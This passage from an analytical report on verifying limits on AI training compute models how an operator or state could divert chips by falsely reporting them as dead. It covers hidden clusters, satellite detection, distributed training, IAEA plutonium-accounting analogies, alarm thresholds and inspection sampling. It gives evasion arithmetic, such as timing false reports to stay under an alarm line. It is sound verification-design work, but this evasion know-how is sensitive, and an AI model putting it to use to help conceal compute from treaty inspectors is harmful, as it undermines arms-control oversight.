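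A hidden cluster also needs technicians. At the interruption rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, a run on 3,000 chips would stop unexpectedly about every 17 hours. Many repairs are manual, such as unplugging an optical connector and plugging it back in, or cleaning dust off a fibre. Teague and colleagues consider underwater data centres an unlikely way to evade a treaty, mainly because of the need for such repairs, and they expect hidden sites on land to be much easier to run.

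Any technician involved might also report the diverted chips. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies but not against states, because a programme run by one government can't easily reach insiders in another country.

### Waiting for enough chips

An evader who diverts 3,000 chips a year gains about eight a day, enough for one server, and has 250 after a month. Nobody seems to have studied how much this slow supply would delay a training run, so the following is simple arithmetic.

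The earlier formula, D × T² ÷ 2, describes a cluster that grows every day and trains from the start. Restarting the job to add a server would lose little time, since even a 25-minute pause each day is less than 2% of the day. Planning the run is harder, because engineers choose the size of a model, and how many examples it processes at each step, to suit the cluster they have. Choices made for 250 chips will work poorly on 3,000.

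The evader could instead collect chips for a while and then train on a cluster of fixed size. If it collects for S years out of a total of T, the run gets

D × S × (T − S) chip-years.

The compute available for training is largest when the evader spends half the time collecting chips. It then equals D × T² ÷ 4, half of the earlier total. Over two years, the evader would collect 3,000 chips in the first year and train on them in the second. The run would get 3.8e25 FLOP, compared with 7.6e25 from the growing cluster.

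Adding chips in batches falls somewhere in between. With four batches a year, the evader loses a quarter of the first year's compute and an eighth of the two-year total. Since waiting chips can do smaller jobs, half is a fair lower bound on the share of compute that slow collection leaves for one large run.

### Would anyone see the building?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, are mostly detectable by outsiders if nobody tries to hide them. Detection becomes much harder below that size.

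The main clue to a hidden site is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are normally found on much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container. Epoch AI, which maps large AI data centres from satellite images, looks for backup generators and electrical substations as well as cooling equipment.

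The 10 MW figure comes from tests of a program that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The largest of those four would hold roughly 3,000 H100s, which nearly matches the central estimate.

Four sites is a small sample, since even a program that found half of all small data centres would miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their number is based on this one analysis. A more determined search might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

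Other evidence suggests that the 10 MW figure is too optimistic. A program can only analyse the images it receives, so somebody first has to look in the right place. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that some sites will be too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that data centres under 100 MW could add up to significant AI compute. Koopmanschap and Barten write that if a state actively concealed a site, nobody could fully rule out that it held 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though a site with 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

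Electricity records have the same weakness. AI chips draw power steadily, and a steady 10 MW is unusual enough for a utility to notice, but a steady 1 MW could also be a cold store or a large hospital. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors could conceivably visit every data centre above 10 MW, but hardly all the smaller ones.

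A hidden site with one year's diverted chips would therefore probably escape a search from above, but it would grow by 3,000 chips a year and pass 10,000 after three years and four months. If each chip needs 1.5 kW, the site would pass 10 MW after a little more than two years. An evader with a fleet of a million chips would reach 10,000 diverted chips in about four months. Either evader would have to spread its chips over several sites to keep each one below that size.

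### Training across several sites

In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, which involves far more data than a normal internet connection can carry. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over home connections would take 5,000 years. A method called DiLoCo greatly reduces the traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites average their changes. Other methods compress the data the sites send.

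*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training that one owner coordinates across several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, from training in which many parties contribute chips and nobody is in charge. An evader would be a single owner but might have to rely on slow connections like those volunteers use.

Training runs over such connections are still small. The largest of 2025 used between 6e22 and 6e23 FLOP, which Epoch AI puts at about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4, xAI's flagship model of that year. As of May 2026, the largest published run to use DiLoCo or its variants was Covenant-72B, at 4.8e23 FLOP. Its chips spent 94.5% of their time computing, so the slow links caused little delay. But 3,000 H100s in one building could do the same amount of computation in less than five days.

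Averaging the copies causes a more serious loss, because they drift apart while training separately. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute, which it extrapolates to a sixfold loss with 10,000 sites. Rahman's model predicts larger losses, with an efficiency of 80% at two sites, 26% at 101 and 15% at 625. The table applies these figures to the 3,000 chips. Its last row assumes 16 chips per site, the limit for unmonitored sites in the strictest proposal.

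| Sites | Chips per site | Efficiency | FLOP per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 100% | 3.8e25 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 80% (Rahman) | 3.0e25 |
| 8 | 375 | 67% (Epoch AI) | 2.5e25 |
| 188 | 16 | About 20% (between Rahman's values) to 36% (Epoch AI's trend) | 7.6e24 to 1.4e25 |

Very small sites also lack the memory for a large model, so the evader has to train a small one for longer than is efficient. Rahman estimates that a run with GPT-4's compute on about 100 small sites would produce a model no better than an efficiently sized one trained with 7.8e24 FLOP. Rahman adds that this comparison overstates the penalty in mild cases, because developers often choose smaller models anyway to make them cheaper to use.

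### Do small sites matter, then?

Rahman thinks they do, and concludes that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed compute limit using sites too small to fall under any proposed registration rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if the methods keep improving, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. Scher and Thiergart expect that several clusters of about 5,000 chips could already share one large run, which is one reason they propose tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. Epoch AI finds that the largest internet-based runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest runs overall.

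Rahman's model is based on experiments with at most 16 copies of models of up to 16 billion parameters, but it extrapolates to as many as 250 times more copies. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact values very uncertain above 1e26 FLOP. Epoch AI doesn't expect internet-based training to catch up with the largest runs this decade, though it considers the technique feasible at that scale.

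But Epoch AI's main reason is that volunteer networks won't gather enough chips, and an evader doesn't depend on volunteers. At 40% utilisation, 3,000 H100s would perform about 1.2e18 operations per second, slightly more than the largest volunteer network that Epoch AI found at the end of 2025. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI also expects developers to build data centres of several gigawatts before they split runs between distant ones, but that is a judgement about cost, which may matter less to a government that wants to hide a run.

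A better objection is that splitting a run wastes chips, which the registry counts. At 20% efficiency, an evader needs five times as many chips for the same result. Rahman recommends chip tracking for this reason and expects authorities to notice if a large number of chips disappeared from tracking. That would catch a sudden mass withdrawal, but it might miss eight false reports a day in a fleet where the verifier accepts 25 failures.

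Distributed training matters less for the example fleet than this debate suggests, because a year's diverted chips fit into one building that satellites would probably miss. It matters more for an evader with a much larger fleet or several years of diverted chips. It also weakens the 16-chip rule, though an evader that kept every site within that rule would lose at least about two-thirds of its compute.

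### Which models could the chips train?

Rahman lists Epoch AI's estimates of 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 6.6e25 for GPT-5, and the developers' published figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1. For Grok 4, Epoch AI's comparison with the internet-based runs implies about 5e26. The next table shows how long an evader would need to match each total if it diverted 3,000 more chips each year. One column assumes that every chip trains from the day it is diverted, and the other assumes that the evader spends half the time collecting chips.

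| Model | Training FLOP | H100 chip-years | Growing cluster | Collect, then train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3e24 | 260 | 5 months | 7 months |
| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | 1,700 | 13 months | 18 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | 3,000 | 17 months | 2 years |
| GPT-5 | 6.6e25 | 5,200 | 22 months | 2 years 8 months |
| Grok 4 | About 5e26 | 40,000 | 5 years | 7 years |

Under the central estimate, an evader could match GPT-4's compute in a year to a year and a half, but would need at least five years to match Grok 4's. By then it would have 15,000 hidden chips, well above the number at which a single site becomes detectable.

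A true failure rate of 1% would let an evader divert 8,000 chips a year. A cluster growing at that rate would match the training compute of GPT-4 in about eight months and of Grok 4 in a little over three years. If the evader could divert only the 95 chips a year hidden by random variation in failures, matching even GPT-4 would take nearly six years.

An evader would also fall behind if other developers kept scaling up. Its total compute grows ninefold between the end of the first year and the end of the third, while the largest training runs would grow 25-fold at the recent pace. If an agreement stopped other developers from scaling up, the same chips would bring the evader closer to the frontier every year.

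### Better methods make the same chips worth more

The compute used to train GPT-4 would produce a better model today, because training methods have improved since that model's release in March 2023. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as mentioned earlier, training a model as good as GPT-4 would take 27 times less compute after three years, or about 62 chip-years. The 95 chips from random scatter alone could supply that in a year.

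Progress might not continue at that pace. An agreement might restrict research into better methods, and for that case Rahman assumes an improvement of 50% a year, based on correspondence with the drafters of the strictest proposal. At that rate, a year's work by 3,000 chips three years from now would be equivalent to 1.3e26 FLOP with today's methods, compared with 1.0e27 FLOP at the faster rate.

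The threefold rate is an average over many models, so it could also be wrong for a cluster of 3,000 chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that several of the most important innovations give different benefits at small and large scale.

Better methods also make hidden sites harder to find. If an ability needs a site of 10,000 chips today, it would need about 3,300 a year later at the faster rate, and satellites could well miss a site that small. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection of hidden sites to be the first part of an agreement to fail as compute requirements fall.

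### What the chips could do without a full training run

An evader could improve an existing model by fine-tuning it (training it further on selected material) instead of training one from scratch. The strictest proposal would ban fine-tuning above 1e23 FLOP, and 3,000 H100s would reach that limit in about a day.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are also easier to spread over separate sites. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project in which more than 800 machines generated the trial answers for reinforcement learning. Generating these answers took four times as much compute as the training itself.

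Research needs even less compute. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out around half of the innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 1e21 FLOP, each. Scher knows of no way to reliably find all clusters of that size. In a year, 3,000 chips could run 38,000 experiments of 1e21 FLOP.

More experiments don't always lead to better models, however, because many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones. Researchers eventually need bigger runs to tell which ideas are worth keeping, and those runs are easier to detect. People who can do this work are also scarce. Scher estimates that there are thousands to tens of thousands worldwide, and guesses that criminal penalties would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls that guess speculative. A shortage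 of researchers would matter less if AI systems took over most of the research, as Scher thinks they may, because a hidden cluster could then run the AI researchers as well as their experiments.

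## How far can alarm thresholds shrink the hidden margin?

Outsiders might never notice a building that holds 3,000 diverted chips, but each of those chips adds one to the operator's count of reported failures. A verifier could therefore set an alarm threshold and question any operator whose reported failures exceed it. Lowering the threshold catches smaller diversions but also flags more honest operators. Nuclear inspectors faced this tradeoff decades before anyone proposed counting AI chips, and the same arithmetic applies to chips.

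### Plutonium that doesn't add up

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that civilian nuclear plants don't supply material for weapons. Reprocessing plants are among its hardest cases, because they extract plutonium from used reactor fuel and handle it as liquids and powders. Suppose such a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 7,500 kg and ships 7,450 kg. By the books, 550 kg should remain. If staff measure only 520 kg, the other 30 kg is "material unaccounted for":

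material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The discrepancy at a plant like this is almost never zero. Powder sticks to equipment, some plutonium leaves with the waste, and every measurement is slightly off. Inspectors therefore compare the discrepancy with its standard deviation, the typical size it would have from measurement error alone. For plutonium reprocessing, the IAEA expects a standard deviation of about 1%.

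An operator can exploit this tolerance by removing some plutonium and leaving the loss unexplained in the books. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms calls this "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). The glossary also describes "MUF tuners", entries such as discarded waste that an operator can use to set the discrepancy to any figure if nobody verifies them. An operator can use unverified reports of dead chips in the same way.

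The IAEA is much stricter about material that comes in identifiable units, such as fuel assemblies. The count should match the records exactly, and any discrepancy calls for an investigation. Chips are also identifiable units, so a chip registry needs a statistical tolerance only if operators can remove chips from the count by reporting failures that nobody verifies.

### Where the factor of 3.3 comes from

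Suppose measurement errors follow a normal distribution and inspectors are willing to flag an honest plant one year in twenty. They then set the alarm threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the average, because 5% of results lie above that point.

A diversion raises the average discrepancy by the amount taken. For inspectors to catch it 95% of the time, 95% of the possible results must lie above the alarm line. The new average must therefore be 1.645 standard deviations above the line, which is itself 1.645 above the old average:

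detectable diversion = (1.645 + 1.645) × standard deviation = 3.29 × standard deviation

In 1990, Marvin Miller of MIT applied this rule to a plant that would reprocess 800 tonnes of fuel a year (Lyman, 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*). With a measurement error of 1% and one inventory a year, the smallest diversion that inspectors could confidently detect was 246 kg of plutonium, about 30 times the 8 kg that the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb.

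Miller's result implies a standard deviation of about 75 kg. If somebody took 8 kg from such a plant, the alarm would go off about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if nobody took anything. To detect 8 kg reliably, inspectors would need to measure the year's plutonium to within 0.03%, about thirty times better than the 1% standard.

The IAEA's advisers recommended a detection probability of 90% to 95% with fewer than 5% false alarms. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports that the agency acknowledged it couldn't meet this standard for a single bomb's worth of material and adopted a weaker goal based on what its instruments could detect. Lyman adds that the agency later seems to have dropped that goal too, possibly because it made the limits of accounting embarrassingly clear.

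### The missing plutonium at Tokai

In January 2003, Japan disclosed that staff at its Tokai reprocessing plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than should have arrived in used fuel since the plant opened in 1977. The shortfall was nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant had processed, enough for about 25 bombs.

A few months later, Japan revised the figure to 59 kg. It attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the fuel's metal casings and 29 kg to radioactive decay. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, since plutonium in waste is very hard to measure.

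Kuperman and colleagues note that the IAEA has never accused Japan of obstructing inspectors in order to divert material, so the operator was probably honest but made bad estimates. Still, the discrepancy was far larger than random error would explain. The plant had processed roughly 7,000 kg in 25 years, or 280 kg a year. If each year's books had an independent random error of 1%, the errors would largely have cancelled, leaving a typical total error of about 14 kg. Even the revised discrepancy of 59 kg is about four times that.

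*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds no known major failure of the strongest non-proliferation inspections. An earlier, weaker system failed repeatedly because it wasn't designed to find secret facilities. That record is mildly reassuring, although it wouldn't include a diversion small enough to pass as measurement error.

### If the verifier knew the failure rate exactly

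Suppose the true failure rate of the example fleet is 9% and the verifier knows it. The yearly count then varies only by random scatter, with a standard deviation of 95 chips. The verifier would set its alarm at 156 above the expected 9,000, or 9,156 reported failures, and the detectable diversion would be

3.29 × 95 ≈ 313 chips a year.

Those chips would perform 3.9e24 FLOP in a full year, about a tenth of the central estimate but four times the strictest proposed limit. Smaller diversions have a fair chance of going undetected.

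| False reports added in a year | Chance of an alarm | FLOP if the chips work a full year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 |
| 50 | 13% | 6.3e23 |
| 95 | 26% | 1.2e24 |
| 156 | 50% | 2.0e24 |
| 200 | 68% | 2.5e24 |
| 313 | 95% | 3.9e24 |

An evader that adds 156 false reports raises its average count to the alarm threshold, so it sets off the alarm half the time. An evader determined to look honest would take fewer chips.

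Watching for longer helps, but slowly. Over three years, the detectable total rises only by a factor of the square root of three, to about 542 chips, or 181 a year. An evader that adds 95 false reports every year has a 54% chance of setting off an alarm on the three-year total, and the chance doesn't reach 95% until almost the eleventh year. The evader would pass the 1e24 limit after about 15 months, with a 31% chance of an alarm by then, and the 1e25 limit after about four years, with a 65% chance.

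These probabilities assume that the evader decides in advance how many chips to take. It could do better by waiting until December, when it knows how many chips have really died. If 9,020 have died, it can falsely report another 130 and stay below the alarm threshold of 9,156. On average, this gives it about 156 chips a year without raising the risk of an alarm. It takes the chips late in the year, so they do little work before January, but it can use them from then on.

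A second alarm on the three-year total would limit this trick to about 270 chips over three years, or 90 a year. The verifier could also keep the threshold secret so that the evader wouldn't know where to stop, but then an honest operator couldn't know what was expected of it.

### Failures that come in groups

If chips fail in groups, the larger scatter described earlier also raises the smallest detectable diversion. For groups of equal size, both the scatter and the smallest detectable diversion grow with the square root of the group size.

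| How permanent failures occur | Scatter | Detectable in one year | FLOP if the chips work a full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip at a time | 95 | 313 | 3.9e24 |
| Servers of 8 | 270 | 880 | 1.1e25 |
| Groups of 25 | 475 | 1,560 | 2.0e25 |
| Racks of 72 | 800 | 2,650 | 3.3e25 |

With groups of 25, the scatter is five times as large, and so is the diversion that the verifier can reliably detect.

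Even a few large group failures increase the scatter substantially. If 90% of failed chips fail singly and the other 10% are lost in whole-rack failures, the scatter is 270, the same as if every failure took out a server. But there would be only 12 or 13 rack losses a year, so a verifier could investigate each one and apply the statistical test to the remaining failures, whose scatter would be about 90.

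If a verifier ignored grouping and set the alarm at 9,156, an honest operator whose chips always failed a whole server at a time would set it off in more than one year in four. The verifier would soon have to raise the threshold, which would benefit evaders. An evader might also prefer an erratic failure record, since the verifier would then need a wider tolerance.

Bad batches like Titan's are an extreme case of grouped failures. Any alarm needs to make some allowance for them, and an evader could try to use that allowance to hide compute.

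### If the failure rate is uncertain

So far the verifier has known the failure rate exactly. Suppose instead that its estimate of 9% has a standard deviation of one percentage point, which is 1,000 chips in the example fleet. Independent uncertainties combine by adding their squares:

√(95² + 1,000²) ≈ 1,004 chips

3.29 × 1,004 ≈ 3,300 chips a year

The detectable diversion is now more than ten times as large as before, and random scatter contributes almost nothing to it. An annual diversion of 3,300 chips is 3.3% of the fleet. By coincidence, Miller's 246 kg is also 3.3% of the plutonium that the plant handles in a year.

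Extra years of observation don't correct an error in the accepted failure rate. The IAEA distinguishes random errors, which average out over repeated measurements, from systematic errors, which stay the same. An error in the accepted failure rate is systematic, and its effect accumulates, so an error of one percentage point amounts to 3,000 chips after three years.

The next table gives the detectable diversion for several degrees of uncertainty, still assuming that chips fail independently.

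| Uncertainty in the failure rate (one standard deviation) | Detectable in one year | Detectable per year, judged over three years | FLOP from the one-year figure in a full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 313 | 181 | 3.9e24 |
| 0.1 points | 450 | 380 | 5.7e24 |
| 0.5 points | 1,670 | 1,650 | 2.1e25 |
| 1 point | 3,300 | 3,300 | 4.2e25 |
| 2 points | 6,590 | 6,580 | 8.3e25 |

A standard deviation of one point is optimistic, given that the public evidence supports estimates from 0.4% to 9%.

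The table also assumes that the verifier recognises how uncertain it is and sets its alarm accordingly. In the central estimate the verifier doesn't do this, and the evader's 3,000 false reports only bring the total up to the expected 9,000. Even the strict alarm at 9,156 would go off in only about 2% of years for this evader, compared with 5% for an honest operator whose chips really failed at 9%. The evader's total varies slightly less because a third of its reported failures are invented and so not subject to chance.

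### How well must the verifier know the rate?

The calculation also works in reverse. To protect a limit of 1e25 FLOP, the verifier must reliably detect a diversion of 790 chips working for a year:

790 ÷ 3.29 ≈ 240 chips

That is 0.24% of the fleet, so the verifier would need to know the failure rate to within about 0.24 percentage points. Scatter accounts for part of that, leaving 0.22 points for error in the rate itself. This tolerance is smaller than the earlier 0.8 points because it is a standard deviation and has to leave room for both false alarms and missed diversions. The 0.8 points was the largest actual error that would keep a year's diversion below the limit.

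An evader that spreads the diversion over three years needs 176 chips a year to reach 1e25, slightly fewer than the 181 that the verifier could reliably detect with perfect knowledge of the failure rate. The alarm would still go off about 94% of the time, but by then the evader would have finished the computation.

This method cannot detect a diversion as small as 1e24 FLOP. That is the output of 79 chips working for a year, and detecting their absence would require a total standard deviation of at most 24 chips, but random scatter alone contributes 95. Research into failure rates would not reduce this scatter, although more reliable chips would. If only 0.4% of the fleet failed each year, as with Delta's A100s, the scatter would fall to 20 chips and the smallest detectable diversion to 66.

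For the 1e25 limit, a verifier would need to measure a failure rate of about 9% to within 0.22 percentage points. That would take honest records covering about 19,000 chip-years, which the example fleet accumulates in ten weeks. Meta's two research clusters accumulated about 22,000 chip-years in the 11 months that Kokolis and colleagues studied, so a published count of permanently failed chips from those clusters would provide enough data.

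But it would come from Meta's chips. Replacements differed threefold between those two clusters, so even a precisely measured rate for one fleet could be wrong for another by far more than 0.22 points. The evader's own records would be more relevant, but the evader could have manipulated them during calibration.

### Counting every week

Miller suggested that reprocessing plants take stock more often. If the 800-tonne plant did so every week, it would handle about 144 kg of plutonium between inventories. With the same 1% error, the smallest detectable loss would fall to less than 5 kg, below the 8 kg that matters. However, Lyman points out that a full inventory takes about a week, so weekly inventories would leave the plant no time to operate. Inspectors instead have to estimate the material inside the pipes and tanks while the plant runs, and those estimates are less accurate.

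A chip registry doesn't have this problem, because it can count reports every day at almost no cost. The example fleet should report about 173 permanent failures a week, with a standard deviation of 13. An alarm set to go off falsely once in twenty years for an honest operator would detect the withdrawal of about 60 chips in a single week. An evader could therefore no longer remove several hundred chips at once and hide them in the annual total.

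An evader could still spread 313 false reports over the year, adding six a week, which is well within the weekly scatter. The verifier would need a weekly test for sudden losses and a cumulative test for gradual ones.

Whether weekly counts expose an evader depends heavily on the failure rate the verifier assumes. The evader in the central estimate, who makes 58 false reports a week, would almost certainly set off the alarm in the first week if the verifier knew that the true rate was 6%. If the verifier believed it was 9%, the same reports would look normal for as long as the agreement lasted.

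Frequent data is useful only if somebody acts on it. In 2001, the operator of the THORP reprocessing plant in England and its European inspectors described the plant's near-real-time accounting as fully operational. According to Kuperman and colleagues, a pipe there later leaked for eight months before the accounting revealed a problem. The operator confirmed the leak a month after that, by which time about 190 kg of plutonium had collected outside the pipe.

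### The price of a tighter alarm

A verifier could lower the alarm threshold and accept more false alarms. The next table compares five thresholds, measured in standard deviations above the expected count. The last column uses the one-point uncertainty in the failure rate.

| Alarm line | Honest operators flagged | Detectable per year, rate known exactly | Detectable per year, rate uncertain by one point |
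|---|---|---|---|
| Any excess | 50% | 156 | 1,650 |
| 1 | 16% | 251 | 2,660 |
| 1.645 | 5% | 313 | 3,300 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 346 | 3,660 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 441 | 4,670 |

Lowering the alarm threshold from three standard deviations to one reduces the smallest detectable diversion by less than half, but honest operators trigger more than a hundred times as many alarms. If the failure rate is uncertain by one percentage point, even a verifier that questioned every operator with an above-average failure count couldn't reliably detect a diversion of fewer than 1,650 chips. Reducing that uncertainty to half a percentage point would let the verifier detect diversions of about the same size with a tenth as many false alarms.

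False alarms also make real ones harder to recognize. Suppose the verifier monitors 100 fleets like the example and knows their failure rates exactly, and one belongs to an evader that diverts 313 chips. With the usual 5% threshold, about five honest operators and the evader set off alarms in a typical year, so only about one alarm in six is genuine. With a threshold of three standard deviations, about four alarms in five are genuine, but the evader goes undetected in nearly two years out of five.

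When the failure rate is uncertain, the same honest operators tend to be flagged repeatedly. Each year, an operator whose chips really fail at 11% will exceed an alarm threshold based on 9%. After three alarms, it might look like a persistent cheat, even though it only bought a poor batch of chips or ran them hot.

Lyman argued in 2005 that the IAEA should accept more false alarms. He said that people had learned to tolerate airport security after the attacks of September 2001, and that losing even one bomb's worth of plutonium could be catastrophic. His later paper with Kuperman and Sokolow gives more weight to the drawbacks of false alarms. They interrupt work at a plant, and too many may lead operators to ignore them or switch off the detection system.

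The view that fits AI chips depends on what happens after an alarm. Flagging one honest operator in six each year is tolerable if the verifier only asks to see a few repair records, but one in twenty may be far too many if an alarm amounts to publicly accusing a rival government.

### What happens after an alarm

The verifier can't tell from a count of 9,200 failures whether the extra chips broke or were diverted. An alarm will do little to deter an evader that expects the verifier to dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, but a verifier that treats every anomaly as a violation will soon drive honest parties out of the agreement by accusing them unfairly. Before the agreement began, the two sides would have to study common faults and agree on a procedure for ruling each anomaly either a technical error or cheating.

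That procedure could include a fault budget, an agreed number of faults that the verifier will accept before becoming suspicious. The idea comes from the design of confidential auditing systems, which are supposed to tell the verifier only whether the prover complied. A fault that someone triggers on purpose can leak one extra bit of information, so the two sides need to agree on how many faults are normal.

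With a budget of 9,156 failed chips a year, an operator would know exactly when to expect questions, and the verifier could ask them without implying guilt. But the budget wouldn't reduce the hidden margin. An evader with a true failure rate of 6% could use the whole budget and divert about 3,150 chips, slightly more than in the central estimate.

Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. The verifier first asks for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides, which studies of arms control have found helpful. It can then investigate a particular site or activity more closely, for example by checking a larger random sample. After that, it can use more intrusive methods that the agreement wouldn't normally allow, such as letting people inspect records previously open only to automated programs.

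These steps have no numbers attached, but a verifier could set an alarm threshold for each one. The next table gives thresholds for the example fleet, assuming that the verifier knows the failure rate.

| Failures above the expected 9,000 | Response | Honest operator | Evader adding 95 | Evader adding 313 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 95 | Request for clarification | 16% | 50% | 99% |
| More than 190 | Closer investigation | 2.3% | 16% | 90% |
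| More than 285 | More intrusive methods | 0.1% | 2.3% | 61% |

An honest operator would be questioned about once every six years and would almost never face the harshest step. An evader adding 313 false reports would face a closer investigation in nine years out of ten. Investigations also take the operator's time and money. Baker and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it gives honest operators a reason to keep good records.

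In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. If the example fleet shut down for a week, it would lose about 1,900 chip-years of work, six times as much as 313 hidden chips do in a year. A shutdown also wouldn't stop this kind of cheating, because it wouldn't affect chips that had already left the declared data centres.

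The last option on the list is a partial penalty, or a penalty applied with some probability, for operators whose results are repeatedly ambiguous. It is meant for evaders that commit many small violations that can't be proved individually. An honest operator has only a 0.4% chance of exceeding the lowest line in the table three years in a row, compared with 97% for an evader adding 313 false reports a year. These figures assume that the verifier has estimated the failure rate correctly. If the estimate is too low, the penalties will fall on honest operators whose chips are less reliable than average.

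All of these steps need deadlines. Another plant in Tokai, which made reactor fuel containing plutonium, could not account for about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open its sealed work chambers and measure the plutonium stuck inside. The operator refused, and the dispute went unresolved until an advocacy group made it public. According to Kuperman and colleagues, the operator then needed more than two years and $100 million to reduce the discrepancy to less than 10 kg, which could still have been more than a bomb's worth. An evader that kept diverting 3,000 chips a year during a two-year dispute would perform 7.6e25 FLOP.

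## How far can checking the failed and silent chips shrink it?

An inspector who asks to see a particular chip may be able to find out whether it is broken, which a failure count can't show. Shavit's 2023 proposal already relies on physical inspections, though mainly of chips that still work.

### Random inspection of working chips

In Shavit's scheme, each chip saves a fingerprint of the model in its memory at random moments, on average once every ten days. Inspectors pick chips at random from the registry, confirm their serial numbers and look for signs of tampering. They also read the chips' fingerprints and compare them with the operator's records of its training runs. One fingerprint from a forbidden run is enough to expose it, so inspectors need to check only a small part of the fleet.

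The number of chips they must inspect in each monitoring period is

s = [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)] × (M ÷ T)

where p is the desired probability of catching the run, M is the length of the monitoring period in days and T is the length of the run. The remaining term, q, is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in the run and saved a fingerprint of it:

q = [H ÷ (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−f × M))

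Here H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the FLOP one chip performs in a day, C is the number of chips the operator owns, and f is the number of fingerprints a chip saves per day.

One of Shavit's examples is a run of 9.9e24 FLOP, just below the proposed 1e25 limit, on a fleet of 100,000 H100s. At full speed the run takes about 115,000 chip-days, so finishing it in 30 days requires about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the fleet. Each of these chips has a 95% chance of saving at least one fingerprint in that time, which makes q about 3.6%. Inspectors have to examine about 63 chips a month to have a 90% chance of catching the run. Shavit's annual figure is 771, slightly more than the formula's 758.

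Using fewer chips for longer hardly helps the evader. It could do the same run with 314 chips in a year, but inspectors would draw about twelve monthly samples during the run. Shavit calculates that stretching a run to up to 100 times its original length reduces the chance of detection by less than 5%.

However, a fingerprint proves a violation only if the chip saved it after the run had passed the limit. The 771 inspections are therefore enough to catch a run that continues to twice the limit. To catch runs at the limit itself, a verifier would have to halve the target size, which would roughly double the number of inspections.

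### Chips that drop off the list

The formula assumes that inspectors can draw any of the operator's chips. If the registry removes a chip as soon as the operator reports it dead, inspectors can no longer draw it. An evader that reports 3,000 working chips as dead can then train on them with no risk from random inspections, however many there are.

Sampling chips listed as working won't reveal false entries among the dead ones, although Shavit writes that the same random sampling can confirm that the registry stays accurate. The proposal's only special provision for dead chips is the footnote allowing an investigation after a large loss, and eight false reports a day probably wouldn't count as one.

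The simplest remedy is to keep a failed chip on the list until the verifier has confirmed what happened to it, as in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. If the evader in the central estimate withdraws its 3,000 chips evenly over the year, they make up 1.5% of the list on average. About 12 of the 771 random inspections would then fall on a diverted chip, and the chance that none would is about one in 100,000. If the evader diverted only 79 chips, enough to reach the strictest limit of 1e24 FLOP in a year, the chance of inspecting at least one of them would be about 26%.

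*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that random audits of a chip register would probably reveal diversion, because a frontier training run needs so many chips. This argument is good when thousands of chips are missing, but weak for an agreement that a few dozen chips could break.

If a chip stores its fingerprints only in its own memory, inspectors may be unable to read them after it fails. Shavit's alternative is for each chip to send its signed fingerprints to a server the verifier trusts, so that they are not lost with the chip.

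### Sampling the failure reports

Inspectors looking for false failure reports can find them much faster by sampling only those reports. In the example fleet, 79 diverted chips are fewer than one in 1,000 registered chips but almost one in 100 reported failures. If F of the R reported failures are false and inspectors check n reports at random, the chance of finding at least one false report is approximately

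1 − (1 − F ÷ R)^n

With 300 false reports among 9,300, checking 100 gives about a 96% chance of finding at least one. The next table shows how many checks give a 95% chance. The first row uses the central estimate of 6,000 real failures, and the other rows assume 9,000. The table also assumes that an inspector always recognises a false report.

| False reports in a year | All reported failures | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
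|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (central estimate) | 9,000 | 8 |
| 790 (1e25 FLOP in a full year) | 9,790 | 36 |
| 300 | 9,300 | 91 |
| 95 (random scatter) | 9,095 | 281 |
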